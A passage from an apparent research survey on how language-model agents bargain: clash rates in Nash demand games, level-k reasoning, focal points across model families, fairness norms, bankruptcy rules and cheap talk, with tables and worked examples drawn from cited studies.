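Using each agent's average rigidity across its clashes gives about 7 percent instead. The average is misleading because most clashes are between a firm demand of 50 and a soft demand of 60, so one side usually gives way.

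Reiley and Mullin's requirement of a complete strategy is useful here because predicting final disagreements requires knowing what each agent would do, at each of its own demands, in response to each demand its partner might make. A developer who makes an agent more rigid should also measure its opening demands again, since rigidity and opening demands were linked in the models of commitment.

### When the agent has beliefs about its partner

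The formula assumes that an agent makes the same demands with this partner as it did when tested alone. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) tests how much a description of the partner can change those demands. It uses level-k reasoning, in which a level-0 player does not think about its partner and a player at each higher level makes the best reply to the level below.

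An ordinary demand game cannot distinguish all these levels. If a level-0 player asks for 15 out of 20, the best reply is 5, and the best reply to that is 15 again. Zhang and Sarkar therefore changed the payoffs. The players demand whole numbers from a prize of 20. If the demands total more than 20, the player with the smaller demand gets 80 percent of that demand and the other gets nothing. If two such demands are equal, neither player gets anything.

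Under this rule, the best reply to a greedy partner who asks for 20 is 19, which earns 15.2. The best reply to 19 is 18, and undercutting by one remains the best reply until the partner asks for 11. At that point, asking for 10 would earn 8, while asking for 9 makes the demands compatible and earns 9. As the described partner becomes more sophisticated, the correct demand falls from 19 to 11 and then to 9, even though the prize stays the same.

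Four models each played 200 trials with a description of the partner and another 200 in which they could instead look up 30 of the partner's past demands. The table shows how often they gave the scored answer.

| | Partner described | Partner described, at most one level off | Past demands only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 49% | 91% | 2% |
| **Qwen 3.6 27B** | 83.5% | 94% | 1% |
| **Gemma 4 31B** | 88% | 89.5% | 2.5% |
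| **DeepSeek v4 Pro** | 86.5% | 89% | 0.5% |

When the prompt described the partner, the models moved their demands across half of the available range, mostly in the right way. Sonnet usually worked out each step correctly, and its errors came mainly from stopping one step too early. A solo demand distribution from a prompt that leaves out the partner would not show these shifts. To predict a real encounter, a researcher has to give the agent the same information it will have when deployed.

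These scores do not measure how well the models avoid clashes. The correct response to a demand of 20 is to ask for 19, because the modified rule rewards this clash. Under the ordinary rule, the same demands would leave both sides with nothing.

The scoring is at least partly responsible for the very low scores in the last column, so they don't establish that the models could not learn from a partner's record. The past demands came from a simulated player that favoured its best reply but did not always choose it. By Zhang and Sarkar's formula, a level-1 player asks for 19 about 41 percent of the time and usually asks for slightly less otherwise. The answer scored as correct against this player is 18, which would be best if the player always asked for 19. Against the demands the player actually makes, 18 earns about 5.9 on average, while 15 earns about 10.5.

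The same problem appears at a higher level. When 11 is the answer scored as correct, it earns about 6.1 against the simulated player, while 10 earns about 8.4. But 10 is not the correct answer at any level, so it counts as wrong even under the more lenient scoring.

The same models used past choices much better in another of the study's games, giving the answer scored as correct in 80.5 to 90.5 percent of trials. In that game, players request sums of money and earn a bonus for undercutting each other by exactly 2. The noise setting was the same but has less effect there, because a level-1 player makes its best reply about 96 percent of the time. The models can infer something from a record of past choices when the pattern is clear. The published scores do not show whether their "wrong" demands in the demand game were good replies to a noisy record.

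An agent may also know which model its partner runs on. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told thirteen models that their partners were running the same model, then had them play one-round games without communication. Two models consistently earned more than the Nash equilibrium predicts, while most models with downloadable weights made smaller gains that depended heavily on the game. If knowing which model its partner runs on changes a model's demands, a demand distribution measured without that information will give the wrong clash rate.

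### Shared prompts and random choices

The formula also assumes that the two agents choose independently. This assumption can fail even if the agents belong to separate companies that don't communicate, for instance if both agents receive instructions from the same trading platform.

Suppose both agents ask for 60 when the instructions call the encounter a negotiation and 40 when they call it a partnership, and each word appears half the time. Pooling all the demands gives each agent an even chance of asking for 60, so the formula predicts clashes in 25 percent of encounters. But if the platform always sends both agents the same wording, both ask for 60 half the time, and the true rate is 50 percent. The solution is to calculate the rate for each combination of wordings and weight the results by how often each combination occurs.

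A developer may not be able to set the distribution of an agent's demands by telling it how to randomize. According to *Failure to Mix* (2025), language models struggle to give answers with the probabilities they are asked for, so an agent told to ask for 60 a third of the time, as in the earlier equilibrium, may not do so. The game-theory framing also appeared to influence the models in a variant of matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Demands from a bare game over tokens may also not carry over to a business negotiation.

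The clash rate also depends on temperature, a setting in most language models that controls how random their output is. Affonso set it to 1.0, and Zhang and Sarkar set it to 0.2. For a model that chooses its demand in a single step, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.2 raises each probability to the fifth power and then rescales them to add up to one. Agent A's 80–20 mix becomes about 99.9 to 0.1, and its clash rate with a copy of itself falls from 36 percent to about 0.2 percent. The effect is harder to calculate for models that reason before answering, because the temperature affects every word of the reasoning. For both kinds of model, tests should use the same temperature the company will use.

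### Learning over repeated rounds

Agents that meet repeatedly can react to each other's past demands. *Indirect Dynamic Negotiation in the Nash Demand Game* (2024) models a player whose last demand was no more than half of the total. If the demands clashed, this player stays close to its old demand, because the partner must have asked for much more. If the demands were compatible, the player raises its own proportionally and expects the partner to do the same. Demands of 40 and 50 out of 100 would then become about 44 and 56, which add up to the total without clashing.

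The plan fails if the partner raises its demand by more. In a sample transcript from *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026), Phi-3-medium demands $0.40 of a dollar and its partner demands $0.50. In the next round, Phi-3-medium raises its demand to $0.45, almost exactly the proportional increase, but its partner demands $0.75 and both get nothing. The transcript shows that a successful first round can lead to a clash in the next, though a single transcript cannot show how often this happens.

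Even without learning, the clash rate per round does not determine how many pairs ever clash. Suppose A and B meet for ten rounds. If they draw new demands each round, they clash in 22 percent of rounds, and about 92 percent of pairs clash at least once. If each agent draws a demand once and keeps it, the average rate is still 22 percent, but 22 percent of pairs clash in every round and the rest never do. A company that needs at least one deal faces a much greater risk under the second pattern.

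### Looking for a measure of rigidity

Solo demand distributions are fairly easy to collect, but the disagreement formula also requires a measure of each agent's rigidity. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proposed one possible measure, the Concession-Rigidity Index. They had four OpenAI models bargain over a house in self-play, with 100 negotiations per model, and compared the results with earlier human data. The seller could accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer could pay no more than $235,000.

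To calculate the index, Shah and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve to each side's offers over time. The curve has a parameter *a* for how sharply the offers change. Most of the movement happens within a window of about 1.32/|*a*| rounds, so for a negotiation of *T* rounds they define

index = 1 − 1.32 / (|*a*| × *T*).

In a five-round negotiation, *a* = 2 gives an index of 0.87 and *a* = 0.5 gives 0.47. The index is near 1 when the negotiator concedes in one short burst and near 0 when it spreads its concessions out.

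The index measures the timing of concessions. Their size does not appear in the formula, so a seller that suddenly gives up $15,000 can score the same as one that suddenly gives up $500. A perfectly rigid negotiator, one that never moves, has no meaningful score because many values of *a* fit a flat line equally well. If the fitting procedure happens to return a small value, the index will be close to zero or negative.

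The results from the natural-language negotiations show why this matters.

| | Buyer's index | Seller's index | Median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 0.64 | 0.72 | $230,000 |
| **GPT-4.1-mini** | 0.008 | 0.58 | $225,000 |
| **GPT-4.1-nano** | 0.39 | 0.61 | $228,500 |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 0.22 | 0.74 | $225,000 |
| **o4-mini** | 0.11 | 0.56 | $226,300 |

GPT-4.1-mini's buyers had a near-zero index but typically captured the whole gain, since the median price was the lowest the seller could accept. Their offers centred on $225,000, which suggests that they barely moved. Some of the sellers revealed their lowest acceptable price early, against instructions, so the buyers may not have needed to be stubborn. The low index did not mean that the buyers gave in, although Shah and colleagues interpret it as a sign that they were too compliant.

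Elsewhere, Shah and colleagues describe the index as the share of turns in which an agent refuses to concede or repeats its previous offer. That share would be closer to a measure of rigidity, but the formula does not calculate it. They also propose a variant that counts the time spent conceding at more than a tenth of the maximum speed, but the size of the concession cancels out of that too. Their tables include prices but no disagreement rates, so they cannot show whether any version of the index predicts impasse.

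The two-step game that Roth and Schoumaker used with people is a better basis for a test. A researcher could assign a language model a demand, tell it that its partner has made an incompatible one, and let it either repeat its demand or accept what the partner's demand leaves. With three possible demands on each side and 100 repetitions of each pair, this would take 900 queries per model and show whether how often a model repeats its demand depends on what each side asks for.

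Affonso's data could provide a rougher estimate. For the cooperation games, he calculated how often each model cooperated after its partner defected, which ranged from 0.3 percent for Gemini 3 Flash to 24.1 percent for Ministral 14B. The same method would measure how often a model kept its demand after a clash. But the 100 tokens from the failed round are gone by then, and the model is choosing a demand for a new 100. It might keep its demand so that its partner asks for less in later rounds, but accept the partner's terms if there were only one prize to divide.

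## Focal points across language-model families

Two agents can agree on a division without talking if the same division is obvious to both. For language models, this may depend on whether they belong to the same family, meaning a line of models that one developer trains in similar ways, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen. If models in one family default to an equal split and models in another default to a proportional split, they could make incompatible demands and fail to reach a deal.

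*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested how well more than 20 models coordinate without communicating. Most are open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, well behind today's best. In most of the tasks the players have no conflict of interest, so the results show which option a model picks as the obvious one rather than which demands it would hold to. One task, the Bargaining Table, does involve dividing something.

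### Measuring agreement

The study's basic measure is the coordination index, the probability that two randomly chosen players gave the same answer. If *n* players answer a question and *m*ⱼ of them choose option *j*, then

coordination index = the sum of *m*ⱼ(*m*ⱼ − 1) over all options, divided by *n*(*n* − 1).

Suppose ten players choose among five options, and the options get 6, 2, 1, 1 and 0 votes. The index is (30 + 2)/90, or about 0.36. The normalised index multiplies this by the number of options, which gives 1.78. Players who choose at random score about 1, so these players match 1.78 times as often as chance. With five options, the highest possible score is 5.

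The index can mislead when it pools several families. If one family always answers "Saturday night" and another always answers "Monday morning", each has an index of 1. Pooling equal numbers of answers from both gives about 0.5, although a pair from different families never matches. For two large groups of equal size,

pooled index = ¼ × first group's index + ¼ × second group's index + ½ × match rate between the groups.

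When two companies use different models, the last term is the one that matters, but Aharon and colleagues do not report it for pairs of model families. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) did pair different models, which gave the same answer 53 percent of the time when told to coordinate.

Matching is also a stricter requirement than reaching a deal. Demands of 40 and 50 out of 100, for example, are compatible but do not match.

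### Where models match people and where they fail

The questions come from a 2010 experiment by Bardsley and colleagues, who gave 14 multiple-choice questions to people in Amsterdam and another 14 to people in Nottingham. Each question has three versions. In "pick", players choose any option, in "guess", they guess what a partner chose, and in "coordinate", both players are paid only if they choose the same option. Aharon and colleagues asked each model each question 90 times, using three random orderings of the options.

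The table gives average normalised scores. Its last two columns show results with the "culture" prompt, an added instruction described below.

| | People | Llama | Qwen | Llama, culture prompt | Qwen, culture prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Amsterdam, pick** | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 | 2.34 | 2.98 |
| **Amsterdam, guess** | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.00 |
| **Amsterdam, coordinate** | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 | 2.59 | 2.80 |
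| **Nottingham, pick** | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 | 2.48 | 2.47 |
| **Nottingham, guess** | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 | 2.47 | 2.58 |
| **Nottingham, coordinate** | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 | 2.66 | 2.31 |

With the ordinary prompt, the models' biggest advantage over people is in "pick", where nobody is trying to match anyone. People follow their own tastes in this task, while models tend to repeat themselves. Being asked to coordinate raised the score of people in Nottingham from 1.20 to 2.18, but raised Llama's only from 2.21 to 2.50. Much of the models' success therefore seems to come from shared habits, which would be less useful with a partner that has different habits.

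These scores combine models within one family. Aharon and colleagues also pooled seven models from Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss, OpenAI's open-weight family. The pool was competitive with people in Amsterdam but did worse than people in Nottingham when the task was to guess or coordinate. Using a single family greatly improved the scores, because its members gave less varied answers. Aharon and colleagues write that people still outscored single families on those two Nottingham tasks, but their table shows Llama slightly ahead on both. Two companies that choose their models separately cannot count on the gain from using a single family.

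The models failed on some questions that people found easy. One question offered a choice of winning champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. People who were trying to coordinate overwhelmingly chose money and scored 4.33, while the models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71. The models scored slightly higher, at 2.80, when they were simply asked to pick rather than to coordinate.

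Another question offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People who were guessing or coordinating mostly chose Florida, while the models tended to choose whichever option came first. That habit works if both players see the options in the same order, but the experiment shuffled them. When told to choose the option most unlike the others, the models nearly always chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States. They then scored 2.86 on the "coordinate" version, almost the same as people's 2.88. A model that chose Ontario would still have failed to coordinate with a person who chose Florida, so two groups can have similar scores and be incompatible.

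Aharon and colleagues also mixed people's answers with those of GPT-oss-120B, the larger GPT-oss model. On the Nottingham "coordinate" questions, the mixture scored about 1.3, which is 0.87 lower than people alone. If half the answers came from people and half from the model, the formula for pooled groups implies that a person and the model matched at about the chance rate at best. However, the model was told that its partner was another language model, so its answers were not aimed at matching a person's.

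### Central options, culture and reasoning

An option can stand out because it is the only one with some property, the only one without it, the most central or the most extreme. Aharon and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to help sort the answers by these features. In Nottingham, GPT-oss-120B favoured central options, while people used a wider range of features. This may be why the models did worse there. However, the analysis covers only one model, and "central" is a loose description of a choice among prizes or states.

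A preference for the centre would help agents make compatible demands in a symmetric demand game, where 50 is both the middle demand and the equal split. It is less reliable when the agents consider different ranges. An agent that considers only demands from 50 to 75 would take 62.5 as the centre, while one that considers the whole range would take 50.

The "culture" prompt placed the model in Amsterdam or Nottingham and, in the "guess" and "coordinate" versions, paired it with a person from the same city. It raised every score in the table. On a question about times of the week, it moved nearly all the models' answers to Saturday night, the choice people favoured, and the score on the "coordinate" version was 4.74. It did not help with the question about Florida and Ontario.

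The prompt named a city, stated that the model's partner came from there, and replaced a language-model partner with a human one. Because these changes came together, the experiment cannot show which mattered most. Two companies could copy the method only if both gave their agents the same background, since an agent with Amsterdam in its instructions might choose different focal points from one with Nottingham.

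More reasoning did not clearly improve results. At higher reasoning settings, GPT-oss-120B often wrote elaborate justifications for choosing the first item on a shuffled list. One question offered the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. People who were guessing mostly chose 2000. With high reasoning and the culture prompt, GPT-oss-120B often chose 1978 because Nottingham Forest won the football league that year. Many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number among them. Thinking longer can give a model more reasons to choose an option without helping it predict which reason its partner will use.

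### The Bargaining Table

These scores may not carry over to bargaining. According to *Focal Points and Payoff Information in Tacit Bargaining*, experiments have found that a conflict of interest between the players inhibits focal-point reasoning.

The Bargaining Table includes such a conflict. A blue player and an orange player each have a square on a 9-by-9 board scattered with numbered disks. Each player separately assigns every disk to one of the two squares. If they agree on a disk, the owner of the chosen square gets its value. If they disagree, both lose 20 percent of its value, so each player loses 1 in a dispute over a disk worth 5.

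On a board with five disks, each player has 32 possible assignments, which gives 1,024 combinations. The players agree about every disk in 32 of these, and each of the 32 is a Nash equilibrium. The other combinations are not equilibria, and both players lose something in each.

The human games come from *Using a Stochastic Agent Model to Optimize Performance* (Mizrahi, Zuckerman and Laufer, 2020), in which 41 students played as blue and 52 as orange on ten fixed boards. They did not learn the results between boards. The natural focal point is to give each disk to the nearer square. If both players did this throughout, each would get 52 points, so the disks are worth 104 points in total. This rule favours one player on eight of the ten boards, which gives the other a reason to depart from it.

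Aharon and colleagues replayed these records with GPT-oss in place of one player. The table also includes two fixed strategies. An agreed point adds 1 to the players' total payoff and a disputed point subtracts 0.4, so the share of value in dispute is (104 − total)/145.6.

| Blue player | Orange player | Blue's points | Orange's points | Total | Value in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Student** | Student | 23.8 | 27.6 | 51.5 | 36% |
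| **GPT-oss** | Student | 29.1 | 31.7 | 60.8 | 30% |
| **Student** | GPT-oss | 27.7 | 33.6 | 61.3 | 29% |
| **Nearer-square rule** | Student | 31.7 | 33.9 | 65.6 | 26% |
| **Claims every disk** | Student | 37.5 | −11.1 | 26.4 | 53% |

GPT-oss earned more than the students it replaced, and its partners earned more too. Aharon and colleagues report that GPT-oss-120B's missed equilibria were comparable to those of a player who always follows the nearer-square rule. These results compare a model with people, so they do not show how one model family would do against another.

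GPT-oss must have been better at choosing which disks to claim, since it did not ask for less than the students did. When blue claims every disk, the disputed disks are exactly the ones that orange also claims, so the last row shows that orange students claimed 53 percent of the value. The matching game with a greedy orange player gives 51 percent for blue students. Together with the payoffs, these figures imply that GPT-oss claimed about 51 percent as blue and 57 percent as orange.

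The same calculation separates two kinds of dispute among the students. Both players claimed the same 20 percent or so of the value, and about 16 percent went unclaimed because each player assigned it to the other. In a Nash demand game, only the overlapping claims would count as incompatible demands.

The small penalty also favors greedy play, because claiming any disk is better than giving it away if the other player has more than a one-in-seven chance of conceding it. That is why claiming every disk earned blue 37.5 points, more than GPT-oss earned. When told to maximize its own payoff, GPT-oss-120B earned 27.3 points as blue, slightly less than the 28.5 it earned without that instruction.

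In many business negotiations, one unresolved term can prevent the whole deal. If each of five disks had an independent 30 percent chance of a dispute and any dispute cancelled all the payoffs, players would get nothing on 83 percent of boards. Players would probably be more cautious under that rule, but a 30 percent dispute rate per disk is still not the disagreement rate for a whole contract.

The larger GPT-oss model was a much better partner than GPT-oss-20B. Each earned about 28.5 points as blue, but orange students averaged 32.0 with the larger model and 18.8 with the smaller. A developer that looked only at its own agent's score would miss this difference. More reasoning again barely changed either player's payoff.

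The model families may differ slightly. Without special instructions, GPT-oss assigned itself slightly fewer disks than Llama and Qwen did, and earned marginally less. All of them played against students, so the results don't measure how often the models would have disputed disks with each other.

### What different families consider fair

In Roth's experiments, people could call either of two splits equal. Several recent studies test which kind of fairness language models prefer when people's needs or values differ, usually with the model as a neutral planner.

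Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro divide goods among people who valued them differently. One of their examples shows how different norms for dividing goods could lead negotiators to make incompatible demands. The first person values three goods at 45, 20 and 35, and the second values them at 35, 40 and 25. Giving goods 1 and 3 to the first person produces the largest total value, while giving goods 2 and 3 to the second makes the worse-off person as well off as possible. If each person's agent followed the rule that favours its side, both would claim good 3, but if the agents swapped rules, neither would claim it.

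The models rarely proposed the allocation that made people most equally satisfied unless it also had some other attractive property. Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed envy-free allocations, in which nobody prefers another person's share, in 51 percent of its responses, compared with 44 percent for people. But when GPT-4o and Claude chose from a menu of allocations, they consistently favoured equal satisfaction. A model's apparent norm may thus depend on whether it proposes an allocation or chooses one from a menu.

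Newer models also lean towards equality, though to different degrees. In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026), all 11 models favoured justice over other medical values when allocating resources, and most often took it to mean equal distribution rather than priority for those in need. The preference for justice ranged from 57 percent for Qwen3-14B to 70 percent for DeepSeek-V3. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), agents with different needs talked before requesting resources. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents made equal requests most often (15.9 percent of rounds) and GPT-5 Mini agents least often (10.7 percent). If model families share a default of equal division, their negotiators should make incompatible demands less often than human bargainers who each favour a different norm.

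A company's instructions could easily override that default. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) had models allocate aid and measured how much more they gave when hardship had structural causes than when it was the applicant's own doing. The median gap was $165 with a minimal prompt, $280 when the prompt named need as the criterion and $381 when it named merit. The ranking of models changed less across prompts than the amounts did. Two companies that use the same model but describe the task differently could therefore differ more than two model families given the same prompt.

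A model's answer as a planner is also an unreliable guide to what it would demand for itself. All four of Hosseini and Khanna's models changed their answers when they became participants, while people's answers did not change significantly. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge their own share of a pirate treasure split four ways. The models, which included GPT-5.6-Terra and Gemini 2.5 Pro, applied stricter standards than people. They almost never accepted a swap that made them worse off to help another pirate, whereas people sometimes did.

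Strict fairness standards can make agreement impossible when the goods are indivisible. If two agents both want a single diamond and there is nothing else to divide, no allocation is envy-free. But Han and colleagues asked each model about a fixed allocation and did not pair models with each other. They also left out fairness based on need or merit, the kind most likely to cause disagreement between two companies that contributed different amounts.

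Most studies in which models bargain let them revise their demands. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), buyers and sellers with private information achieved about 95 percent of the possible gain, and the buyer's share was most often near 56 percent. Agents could reach such results even if their first demands were incompatible. *PieArena* analyzes which model gets the larger share across 156 pairings, but it includes only successful deals in that analysis.

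None of these studies measures how often different families make incompatible demands when their claims are unequal and they cannot talk first.

### A test of clashes between families

Bankruptcy is a suitable problem because law and philosophy already offer several respectable rules for dividing assets among creditors when there isn't enough to pay them all. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (2026) describes four. Suppose a failed supplier has 100 left and owes 180 to one company and 60 to another.

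| Rule | Company owed 180 | Company owed 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal awards** | 50 | 50 |
| **Talmud rule** | 70 | 30 |
| **Proportional** | 75 | 25 |
| **Equal losses** | 100 | 0 |

The smaller creditor claims only 60 of the 100, so under the Talmud rule the larger creditor gets the other 40 and the two split the 60 equally. An equal-losses rule would subtract 70 from each claim, leaving 110 for the larger creditor and −10 for the smaller. Since the smaller creditor cannot receive less than zero, the larger one gets the whole 100.

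If each side's agent were equally likely to follow any of the four rules, their demands would clash in 6 of the 16 combinations, or 37.5 percent of the time. Another 6 combinations would leave money unclaimed. In the remaining 4, both agents would follow the same rule and agree.

A researcher could ask each family for a final demand in each role, with the same wording and no information about the partner. Five families with 100 demands per role would need 1,000 queries. The researcher could then use the solo demand distributions to calculate a clash rate for all 25 combinations of larger and smaller creditor, including the five same-family pairs that serve as a control. Both role assignments matter because swapping roles can change whether two agents clash. A proportional agent asks for 75 as the larger creditor and clashes with an equal-awards partner who asks for 50, but if they trade places,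 the proportional agent asks for only 25 and the demands are compatible.

A second control would give both companies claims of 120. All four rules then recommend 50–50, so any clashes must have another cause, such as greed or inconsistent answers. Researchers could also ask each model what a neutral judge should award before assigning its role. This would help show whether the model changes its standard of fairness to suit its side.

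The researcher should then rerun the cross-family pairs, this time telling each agent its partner's family, since this may change what the agent demands.

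## Talking before the demands are made

Two agents that can't talk have to guess each other's demands or hope that one split is obvious to both. Most real negotiators can talk first. Economists call messages cheap talk if sending them doesn't lower the sender's payoff, they bind nobody and they can't be verified, so an agent that announces a demand of 60 can still ask for 70. But such messages can prevent a clash if the other side has a reason to believe them.

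### When a cheap message is believable

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, propose two tests for a message about what the speaker plans to do. A message is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry out the plan once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

Suppose two agents each sign one of two contracts. One contract gives the first agent 75 and the second 25, and the other reverses the shares. If they sign different contracts, both get nothing. This game is a battle of the sexes, and an agent's announcement that it will sign its favourite contract passes both tests. A listener who believes the announcement will sign that contract too, so the speaker has no reason to switch. A promise to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma fails both tests, because the speaker gains by breaking it and wants the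 listener to believe it even when planning to break it.

Even believable messages may not prevent incompatible demands if both agents speak, because the messages cancel out when each agent announces its own favourite contract. Farrell and Rabin compare this to two people who meet on a sidewalk and keep stepping to the same side.

Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, analyzed how much talk can help in this situation. His example is two firms considering a market with room for only one, but he notes that the analysis also applies to bargaining. In the model, as Crawford (1998) describes it in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, both players announce their plans simultaneously in each round. They treat the first compatible pair of announcements as an agreement and ignore all the others. If they run out of rounds without agreeing, they choose as they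 would have without talking.

With the 75–25 contracts and no talk, each agent signs its favourite with probability 3/4 in equilibrium. The agents sign the same contract in 37.5 percent of encounters and average 18.75 each. Now let them make one round of announcements. Giving way yields 25 if the other agent insists, which is only a little better than the 18.75 an agent can expect after a failed round. Each agent therefore announces its favourite 90 percent of the time, and the announcements fit in 18 percent of encounters. In the rest the agents fall back on guessing, so the total deal rate is

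0.18 + 0.82 × 0.375 = 49 percent.

The same steps give the deal rates for other contracts.

| Shares in the two contracts | No talk | One round of talk | Unlimited rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **60–40 or 40–60** | 48% | 70% | 80% |
| **75–25 or 25–75** | 37.5% | 49% | 50% |
| **90–10 or 10–90** | 18% | 20% | 20% |

Each extra round of talk helps less than the one before, because an agent that can try again later risks little by insisting now. As the number of rounds grows, the deal rate approaches twice the smaller share. Talk therefore helps most when the agents' favourite outcomes are close together, and helps very little when one side has a lot to lose by giving way.

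### What people do with messages

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989) paired people at random to play a battle of the sexes and compared games with no messages, one-way messages and two-way messages. Crawford's survey combines their results with those of two later experiments by the same team.

| Who can send messages before choosing | Players coordinate |
|---|---|
| **Nobody** | 41% |
| **Both players, one round** | 55% |
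| **Both players, three rounds** | 63% |
| **One player only** | 95% |

In the 1989 experiment, letting only one player send a message nearly eliminated coordination failures, but it did so by deciding who got the larger share, because the players almost always ended up at the sender's favourite outcome. *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?* (Ellingsen and Östling, 2009) reports that only 2 percent of senders announced the option that favoured the receiver.

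Two-way talk works better than one-way talk when the players want the same outcome but are afraid to try for it. In a stag hunt, both players do best by cooperating, but a player who cooperates alone does badly. Crawford reports that players reached the best outcome 90 percent of the time when both could send messages, 53 percent when only one could, and almost never without messages. Each player needed reassurance that the other would cooperate, and a message from only one side does not fully provide it.

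Some bargainers ask for too much, and others ask for too little out of caution. Feltovich and Swierzbinski (2011), in *The role of strategic uncertainty in games*, let people chat before a Nash demand game in which one player had an alternative to a deal. Chat raised efficiency and made people less likely to demand too little or to walk away. Letting them sign binding contracts as well improved results further.

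A suggestion from a third party can also replace talk if it treats the players equally. Crawford describes an experiment by Van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio in which players could not communicate but received a public, non-binding suggestion. When the suggestion was one of three equally good outcomes that treated the players equally, 98 percent coordinated, compared with 40 percent without a suggestion. When it was an unfair outcome, only 16 percent did. Users of a trading platform might also ignore a recommended 70–30 split.

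One-way talk also had an advantage in newer work. In *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information* (Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues, 2025), people played a battle of the sexes in which each player had private information. About 80 percent of messages were truthful, and payoffs were higher when only one player could talk. But one-way talk is not always better. In Bjedov's *Communication and Coordination in a Two-Stage Game*, messages made people more likely to resolve a conflict whether one side or both could send them, and many players learned to take turns getting the better outcome.

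### Language models drawing on a common pool

In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (May 2026), Yiheng Yao, Chelsea Zou and Robert Hawkins tested talk between language models with conflicting goals. Two agents buy from a shared pool, for example 10 wood, 10 stone and 6 gold. Each has a fixed budget and three private projects that turn particular combinations of resources into points. In each round, both agents can send up to five messages before they submit their purchases simultaneously. If their combined purchases of any resource exceed the supply, both get zero, as in the Nash demand game but with several goods at once.

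Yao and colleagues measure how far the agents' goals conflict with a compatibility ratio:

compatibility ratio = the most the pair can earn together / (the most the first agent could earn alone + the most the second could earn alone).

In one scenario, the first agent earns 9 points for every 3 stone, and the second earns 9 points for every 3 stone and 1 wood. Either agent could earn 27 points if it had the whole pool to itself. Together they can earn at most 29, if one takes 9 of the 10 stone and the other makes 2 points from what is left. The ratio is 29/(27 + 27), or 0.54. At a ratio of 1, both agents can earn their individual best in the same round. They can still clash, because each may have several equally good plans, and some combinations of those plans exceed the supply.

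The researchers paired Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash in all six possible combinations, including each model with itself. The pairs played 720 games of four rounds each, or 2,880 rounds. In half of the games, the researchers wiped one agent's memory of earlier rounds before each new round, and in half of the games the projects changed every round. Each model had already solved every scenario alone when it could see both sides' projects, so the scenarios were not too hard.

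The agents made incompatible demands in 15.7 percent of rounds. The rate was 24.7 percent at ratios near 0.5 and 6.9 percent at ratios near 1.

| Pairing | Clash rate, ratio 0.5 | Clash rate, ratio 0.8 | Clash rate, ratio 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5 Mini with itself** | 22.7% | 9.4% | 3.8% |
| **Sonnet 4.5 with itself** | 30.0% | 14.4% | 6.3% |
| **Qwen 3.5 with itself** | 38.8% | 32.5% | 16.3% |
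| **Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 Mini** | 10.6% | 5.0% | 1.3% |
| **GPT-5 Mini with Qwen 3.5** | 16.9% | 13.8% | 6.3% |
| **Qwen 3.5 with Sonnet 4.5** | 29.4% | 16.9% | 7.5% |

Conflicting goals raised the clash rate in every pairing, but the choice of models mattered about as much. At a ratio of 0.5, each mixed pairing clashed less often than either of its models did in self-play. Each figure in the table comes from about 160 rounds, with each group of four taken from the same game, so differences of a few percentage points may be due to chance.

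### How much the talking helped

Yao and colleagues also ran games without messages to find out how the messages affected play. In those games, the agents still saw each other's purchases after every round.

| Compatibility ratio | Rounds without a clash, no talk | Rounds without a clash, with talk | Share of the best total earned, no talk | Share of the best total earned, with talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
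| **0.5** | 21.8% | 69.5% | 18.0% | 63.2% |
| **0.8** | 33.0% | 81.2% | 29.0% | 75.3% |
| **1** | 61.5% | 91.2% | 56.8% | 87.2% |

The games without talk used only self-play, with just 32 rounds for each combination of model, ratio and memory condition. The figures with talk are also from self-play, which is why 69.5 percent is lower than the full set of pairings would give. The difference of nearly 50 percentage points is still much too large for the small sample to explain.

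It is less clear what the messages did, because they let agents both explain what they needed and agree on who would take what. Agents without messages could do neither. A version that revealed both agents' projects but allowed no messages would separate these effects.

The researchers also ran the opposite test, revealing the projects while still allowing messages. In 120 games between Qwen and GPT-5 Mini, this lowered the clash rate from 12.3 to 8.1 percent. At a ratio of 0.5 with both memories intact, the rate fell from 11.2 to 3.8 percent. So some of the clashes came from not knowing what the other side needed, although the agents had been free to tell each other. Qwen and Sonnet did worse than Qwen and GPT-5 Mini at a ratio of 0.5, although Yao and colleagues call the Qwen and GPT-5 Mini pairing the weakest mixed one at that ratio.

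A simple instruction can have some of the same effect. In 20 games at a ratio of 0.5, telling Qwen and Sonnet to begin each round by sharing their projects cut the clash rate from 28.7 to 17.5 percent. When told to reason about the other side's goals, they reached the best total less often than with the ordinary prompt.

### Failures that survive talk

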